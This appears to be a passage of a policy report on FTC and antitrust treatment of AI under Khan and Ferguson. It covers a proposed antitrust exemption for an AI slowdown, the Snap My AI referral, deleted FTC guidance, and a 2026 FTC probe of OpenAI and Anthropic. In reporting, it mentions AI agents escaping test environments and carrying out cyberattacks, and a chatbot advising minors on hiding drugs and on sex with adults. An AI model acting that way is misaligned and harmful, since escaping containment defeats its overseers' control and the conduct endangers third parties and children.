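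Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, posted shortly before the 2024 election that Khan would "be fired soon". He had less reason than Hoffman to dislike her approach to AI. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department filed a brief supporting some of his legal arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The arguments they supported concerned interlocking directorates, where the same person helps run two competing companies. Khan told Krugman that the FTC had been looking at this issue in AI partnerships generally.

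Other investors supported Khan. In February 2024, Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, held an event called RemedyFest with the venture fund Bloomberg Beta. Khan told the audience that government was not the enemy of start-ups, Axios (2024) reported. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, backed her and also had a financial interest. Y Combinator's companies often depend on the clouds and app stores of much larger ones, and they gain if regulators keep those open. They also gain from being bought, so Khan's merger policy could cost them money. Investors' opinions of her depended partly on which of these interests mattered more to them.

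### The "Khanservatives"

JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, spoke at RemedyFest on the same day as Khan. He said she was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a pretty good job, and he approved of her broader view of competition. Reporters were soon using the nickname "Khanservatives" for populist conservatives who liked her work, including Senator Josh Hawley, Representative Matt Gaetz and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

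They praised her fight with Big Tech and rarely mentioned her AI cases. Their own positions on AI varied. In 2023 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which went further than anything the FTC did under Khan. In 2025 Hawley and Bannon opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Sharing her distrust of the companies did not commit them to her theory of who should be liable for an AI tool.

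Vance's position moved closer to Ferguson's. As vice president, he told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

Other conservatives remained critical of Khan. The Washington Examiner's *Lina Khan's career rehab* (2026) accused her of a "one-woman campaign against American businesses" and mocked her work for New York's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani.

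### The 2026 dispute over antitrust exemptions

In September 2026, an official responded to a request from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the same suspicion that Vance had voiced in Paris. Amodei had called for the industry to slow AI development, warning that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He also wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate the slowdown.

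The case for an exemption is that a company which slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. If all the leading companies slow down together, none loses business to the others by being cautious. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products looks a lot like a cartel limiting supply, which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids.

Ferguson responded on September 15 at Georgetown University. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He argued that the regulations would be "barriers to entry" protecting the incumbents from challengers, and that adding an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He did not name Anthropic, said he was giving a personal opinion and noted that Trump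 would set federal AI policy. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that others in the administration agreed.

His argument fits what he wrote in 2024 about hasty rules entrenching large companies, and he explains more clearly how that could happen. New rules would keep small competitors out, and the exemption would let the large ones stop competing with each other. That is a danger if the exemption is broad, but less of one if the law allows only specific safety measures and an agency supervises them. Ferguson did not discuss a narrower version or say whether he thought the risks Amodei described were real.

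Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to add a narrower version, a limited exemption for AI companies, to the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs claim possible harm to paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company would not wait for one. These statements are awkward for the companies, but the plaintiffs must still prove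 an agreement. A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it announces the decision and hopes others will follow.

Some of Khan's allies sounded much like Ferguson. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that Alvaro Bedoya, her former Democratic colleague at the FTC, wrote on September 13 that attempts to avoid antitrust law deserved "deep skepticism". He saw them as a call for "a cartel of billionaire AI companies" that felt threatened by open models. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout grouped the antitrust exemption with two other industry requests, a regulator only for AI and a federal law overriding state laws. She thought all three would free the companies from existing law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse but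 still wanted a structure for safety talks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law allows genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation, or whether companies need clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. If existing law allows it, companies could share safety research without an antitrust exemption, though agreeing on when to release products would remain much riskier.

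Khan posted the same day as Bedoya and proposed a different answer to the problem the exemption was meant to solve, though she did not mention the exemption. Wright quoted her as saying that the authorities could already charge companies and their chief executives over "dangerous, unvetted, or defective products". She also argued that a developer may be using an unfair method of competition if it does something dangerous knowing that this may force its competitors to do the same.

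Khan relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court case about a company that sold sweets to children in packages containing a small gamble. Competitors who thought this was wrong lost sales unless they copied it. The Court held that the FTC could stop the practice even though it wasn't a crime. Khan would apply the same reasoning to AI. If the FTC punished the first company to take a dangerous shortcut, the others would not have to choose between safety and sales, and nobody would need permission to make an agreement.

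It's an ingenious use of the case, and the companies' own warnings would help her, since they suggest that the companies feel pushed into risks they think are wrong. But the practice before the Court was easy to identify, and many sweet makers refused to adopt it. The FTC would have to say which AI development practices are too dangerous, and it would be harder to single out one offender if every leading developer was doing much the same thing.

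Khan and Ferguson hold similar views on the power of incumbents. Two months before his Georgetown remarks, she told Krugman that the largest AI companies could use their access to the White House to win rules that favoured them over start-ups. But while Ferguson was suspicious of companies that asked for new rules, Khan wanted both new legislation and enforcement of existing law. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she rejected a voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House and said that "Congress needs to legislate", as it had for railroads, medicines and nuclear power. Days earlier, Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) had interviewed her for *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* about an essay urging officials to use the laws they already had.

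## Snap's chatbot, the removed blog posts and AI enforcement under Ferguson

On January 16, 2025, the FTC's three Democrats voted to send the Justice Department a complaint against Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, over its AI chatbot, My AI. The vote took place the day before the partnerships report came out, when Khan had four days left as chair.

### The Snap referral

Snap launched its My AI chatbot in February 2023 and warned that it was "prone to hallucination", according to PYMNTS's *Divided FTC Refers Complaint Against Snap's AI Chatbot to Justice Department*. In the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the majority said the complaint concerned alleged "risks and harms" to young users. Staff had first investigated whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, then looked into other possible violations. The majority had "reason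 to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to, which is enough to bring a complaint but is not a finding of guilt.

The FTC must go through the Justice Department when a company violates a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explained. The agency does not usually announce its referrals. The majority said announcing the Snap referral was in the public interest but did not explain why. The most likely reason is that new leadership was about to take over the Justice Department, and a public referral is harder to drop quietly.

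The complaint stayed secret, so the announcement put Snap under suspicion without letting anyone check the allegations. Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025) reported that the agency gave no detail about the harm. The fullest public description of the complaint comes from Snap, which told PYMNTS that it ignored the company's safety work, contained inaccuracies, identified no "tangible harm" and raised serious First Amendment concerns.

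In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and was in "direct conflict" with the First Amendment. He said he couldn't elaborate while the complaint was confidential but promised a longer statement if the Justice Department filed it. His constitutional objection may have resembled the one he made in the Rytr case, since a chatbot's replies are at least as close to speech as a draft review.

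Ferguson and Holyoak stayed out of the vote because they objected to the meeting. Holyoak counted more than thirty matters that the Commission had voted on since January 1, including seven proposed settlements and five complaints. She argued that rushed investigations could weaken the agency's position in court. Ferguson wrote that at least one matter had reached the commissioners less than a week before the vote, and that Democrats should not be surprised when the next majority acted "with equal vigor". That is a short time to consider a lawsuit, but neither of them said that Snap was the late matter, and a hurried vote doesn't show that the staff had investigated badly.

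No public lawsuit had followed by the summer of 2026. In May, the FTC page for the case listed only the majority's statement and Ferguson's. In July, the privacy lawyer Kevin Moriarty wrote in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that neither agency had released the complaint.

### The removed blog posts

In March 2025, two months after Ferguson became chairman, the FTC deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most from Khan's years, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. They included guidance for businesses on AI and on the agency's privacy lawsuits against Amazon and Microsoft. In October, WIRED reported that three more posts about AI had disappeared, two in August and one in September. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* found an error message at the address of one of them.

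The oldest post, "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" (October 3, 2023), described complaints that the public had sent to the FTC. The technology lawyer Yaron Dori summarized them as worries about how companies build AI, how it affects its users and what others do with it. People mentioned companies training models on voice recordings, chatbots giving false information, customer service with no way to reach a human, and scam emails that are harder to spot. The legal news site JD Supra also listed copyright as a concern, and the law firm WilmerHale (2023) noted that the FTC had warned about copyrighted training material before. FTC staff acknowledged that they had not checked the complaints against what companies did, so the post did not establish wrongdoing.

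FTC staff published the second post, *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, on January 3, 2025. It advised companies to take precautions, including looking for possible harm before and after releasing a product, and illustrated each with cases. The agency had alleged that Rite Aid did not test its facial recognition before using it or track how often it wrongly flagged shoppers. It had also alleged that Amazon kept Alexa voice recordings, including children's, and used them to improve its software. The staff repeated Khan's principle of matching liability to "capability and control", and wrote that human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns".

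Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025) noted that Ferguson had voted for nearly all of the agency's consumer protection actions on AI, and predicted that the agency's focus on AI would probably continue.

The FTC's removal of the third post, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", from July 10, 2024, is harder to explain. An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters are published, so that others can run and modify it. The staff argued that such models can increase competition and consumer choice, lower costs, and improve privacy when they run on a person's own device, but warned that lower costs also help spammers and scammers. Andy Jung (2024), in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting*, praised the post on behalf of a technology policy group. He preferred the FTC's existing powers to a California bill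 that he said would punish well-meaning developers when others misused their models.

Khan made the same case to start-up founders at Y Combinator two weeks after the post appeared. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, said that a start-up using an open model could spend its money on a product instead of on training a model, and would not be at the mercy of a closed developer that suddenly raised its prices. She named three risks:

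- A company may attract developers by being open and then close its system once it dominates. She said Facebook had done this to the makers of outside apps.
- A licence may stop people from using the model to compete with its owner.
- Criminals may use open models to clone voices or make sexual images of people without their consent.

Khan did not say who should be liable in the last case, which is hard to resolve with her principle of capability and control. Unlike Rytr, a developer that has published a model's weights can't monitor everyone who uses them or cut anyone off. It can test the model and add safeguards before release, but it has little control afterward. Strict upstream liability could therefore discourage the open models that Khan hoped would help small companies.

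The White House shared that hope. Its AI Action Plan encouraged open models and used the term "open weights", as Gizmodo noted. In September 2025, the month the post disappeared, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, said that open models remove "a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). The FTC is therefore unlikely to have removed the post because it disagreed with the argument. It seems more likely that the agency was clearing out Khan's material in general, but it gave no reason. When Gizmodo asked, it received an automatic reply about the government shutdown.

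An unnamed FTC source told WIRED that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act, Common Dreams reported. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve their records, but taking a page off a website does not by itself destroy the record, so that part of the concern depends on whether the FTC kept copies. Under Biden, the agency had put warning labels on older guidance it disagreed with. This was better because companies could read the old advice and see that the agency's leaders no longer accepted it.

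Deleting the posts did not change the law. Section 5 still applies. The agency set aside its order against Rytr, but any orders it hasn't set aside also still apply. Mintz noted that the January post was not formal guidance even when it was online. A company can still face a case over conduct the posts warned about, even if it never saw them. The removals probably matter most to small companies that can't afford a lawyer to tell them how the FTC has applied the law.

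### IntelliVision and the proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC kept bringing consumer protection cases under Ferguson. The law firm Proskauer concluded in 2026 that the agency was changing which legal theories it would rely on, not retreating from enforcement. Of those theories, Ferguson was most comfortable with deception. In December 2024, when the FTC settled with IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software, he had explained how he would apply that theory to a politically disputed claim.

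IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates in the world, but its software was not among the hundred best algorithms that a federal standards institute had tested. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used 100,000. Ferguson supported those charges without reservation. He wrote separately about the company's claim that its software had "zero gender or racial bias".

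The FTC alleged that the error rates of IntelliVision's software differed substantially by race and sex. For some groups, the software was more likely to match two different people or to miss a match between two pictures of the same person. Ferguson did not accept that unequal error rates are necessarily bias. Someone might instead judge bias by whether the developers meant to discriminate, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or whether the differences reflected something real. He called the question "open to philosophical and political dispute". But he reasoned that because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. Some buyers would reasonably expect equal error rates, which the software did not have.

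This is a sensible way to handle a disputed word. Because the company made a claim about bias, the FTC only has to decide what buyers would reasonably understand from that claim, not what bias really is.

The FTC went further on July 1, 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had ordered it to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. According to Moriarty, the agency reasoned that AI companies present their products as accurate tools that help users reach their own goals, so users expect answers free of a hidden agenda. Under that reasoning, a company that trains a model to distort facts for ideological reasons deceives users unless it tells them clearly enough to change their expectations. A company could still sell a model with a political slant if it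 was open about it.

IntelliVision had advertised its product as having zero bias. In the proposed statement, the FTC relies partly on what AI companies say about their products and partly on a promise it considers implied by the nature of the product. Moriarty compared this to a case against International Harvester, a tractor maker, in which the Commission refused to treat selling a product as an implied promise of basic safety. The Commission said that approach would expand deception "virtually without limits", and it relied on unfairness instead. Moriarty also noted that the new reasoning could extend well beyond politics. Users may also expect a chatbot to protect their data, or not to favour advertisers when it recommends products. A future chair with Khan's views could use Ferguson's reasoning to bring those cases.

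The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they argued that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for a company to distort. Developers train a model on a huge collection of text, and then people choose which kinds of answers it should prefer, so the finished product always reflects somebody's judgement. The groups compared the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to print a disclaimer if their editors put ideology ahead of accuracy, which they thought most people would find outrageous.

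The newspaper comparison is persuasive for contested questions, such as how a chatbot should describe a historical injustice. It is less persuasive if a developer advertises factual reliability but secretly trains its model to give false crime figures. That would be ordinary deception, and the groups agree that the FTC can police marketing claims.

They also warned that a vague statement would let the agency pressure companies informally. Ferguson made much the same objection to the social media report in 2024, when he wrote that a company reads a regulator's suggestion as a threat. He also declined to define bias in the IntelliVision case, but the agency he now leads comes much closer to taking a side by giving "so-called 'equity'" as an example of an aim that might displace accuracy.

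The proposal did less for the White House's campaign against state AI laws. Colorado had already replaced the law that Trump's order singled out. Moriarty argued that even the original law did not force companies to deceive consumers, because they could comply by disclosing what they did. The FTC wrote that a state law requiring deception would conflict with Section 5, but it did not say that any existing law required it. The FTC relied on the doctrine that federal law displaces state laws that obstruct its aims, which Ferguson had called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

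### Whether Ferguson contradicted his Snap dissent

Moriarty, who had advised Khan at the FTC, found the proposal hard to reconcile with Ferguson's opposition to the Snap complaint. The attorneys general of Utah, Texas and Arkansas had brought their own cases against Snap, alleging that the company called My AI safe and age-appropriate even though the chatbot gave advice on hiding drugs from parents and on a 13-year-old having sex with an adult. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it was a straightforward deception case, and Ferguson would seem more willing to act against progressive chatbots than against ones that endanger children.

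But nobody outside the case can say whether the Snap complaint was similar, and the little that is public suggests it may not have been. The majority wrote about risks and harms to young users, not false claims, and Snap complained that the FTC had found no tangible harm. That sounds more like an unfairness charge, and Ferguson had already rejected one against Rytr. He could have opposed the Snap complaint for similar reasons and still supported a case about false safety claims.

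Ferguson's First Amendment objection is harder to explain. If the Constitution protects what My AI told teenagers, it should also protect what other chatbots say about politics. Ferguson could answer that the government may punish false advertising, but that answer is strongest when a company has made an explicit claim. Moriarty said there might be a good explanation, but that the FTC no longer had any Democratic commissioners who could confirm or dispute it. Ferguson could clear up much of this by publishing the analysis he promised in January 2025.

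On September 11, 2025, under Ferguson's chairmanship, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies for a study of chatbots and children (Swift and Miller, 2025, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*). The companies were Snap, Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The commissioners approved the study 3–0, according to the news site The Deep Dive.

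The FTC said that chatbots designed to talk like a friend may lead children and teenagers to trust and form relationships with them. It asked companies how they test the chatbots for safety, limit children's use and warn parents. It also asked how they make money from the chatbots and share users' data. Ferguson called protecting children "a top priority", alongside encouraging innovation. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Character.AI promised to cooperate, and that they and Meta had announced parental controls or other safety features for teenagers.

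Ferguson opposed a complaint that Snap had harmed young users, but he was later willing to ask the company, through the study, how it protected them. The study weakens the suggestion that he did not care about the risk to children. It doesn't show what he thinks the law requires, because it involves no accusations.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, Ruberry (2026) called the investigation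 the first major regulatory action in the United States since reports of those incidents. The FTC's confirmation came a day after technology leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House that Khan rejected.

The FTC was investigating unfair or deceptive acts and could demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarised reports by ABC and CBS. Unlike a 6(b) study, the investigation could lead to penalties. The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit research group. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists METR with the companies in its headline, but the FTC may only want evidence from the group and not be investigating it.

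The agency has not said which conduct it is examining. A deception case might concern a company's claims about how safely it tests its agents. An unfairness case may be difficult if an agent broke into a company's website but did little harm to the site's users. Khan's staff told developers in the deleted January 2025 post to assess and reduce such risks before release, and Ferguson's staff might now have to make a similar argument.

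Khan argues that existing law already applies to AI developers, including their chief executives. It is hardest to apply to the executives, because prosecutors or regulators would usually have to connect them personally to the unlawful conduct. But the threat of a personal charge would give executives a stronger reason to stop a risky release than a penalty their company could afford.

The FTC's investigation was already under way, but not yet public, when Khan made that argument on September 13, 2026. The investigation is some evidence that the agency was not ignoring the laws it had, though it could end without a case. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to say more, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). On October 8, Gold's *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe* (2026) reported that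 the investigation was moving forward but that questions remained about how deep it would go, given the Trump administration's light touch on AI.
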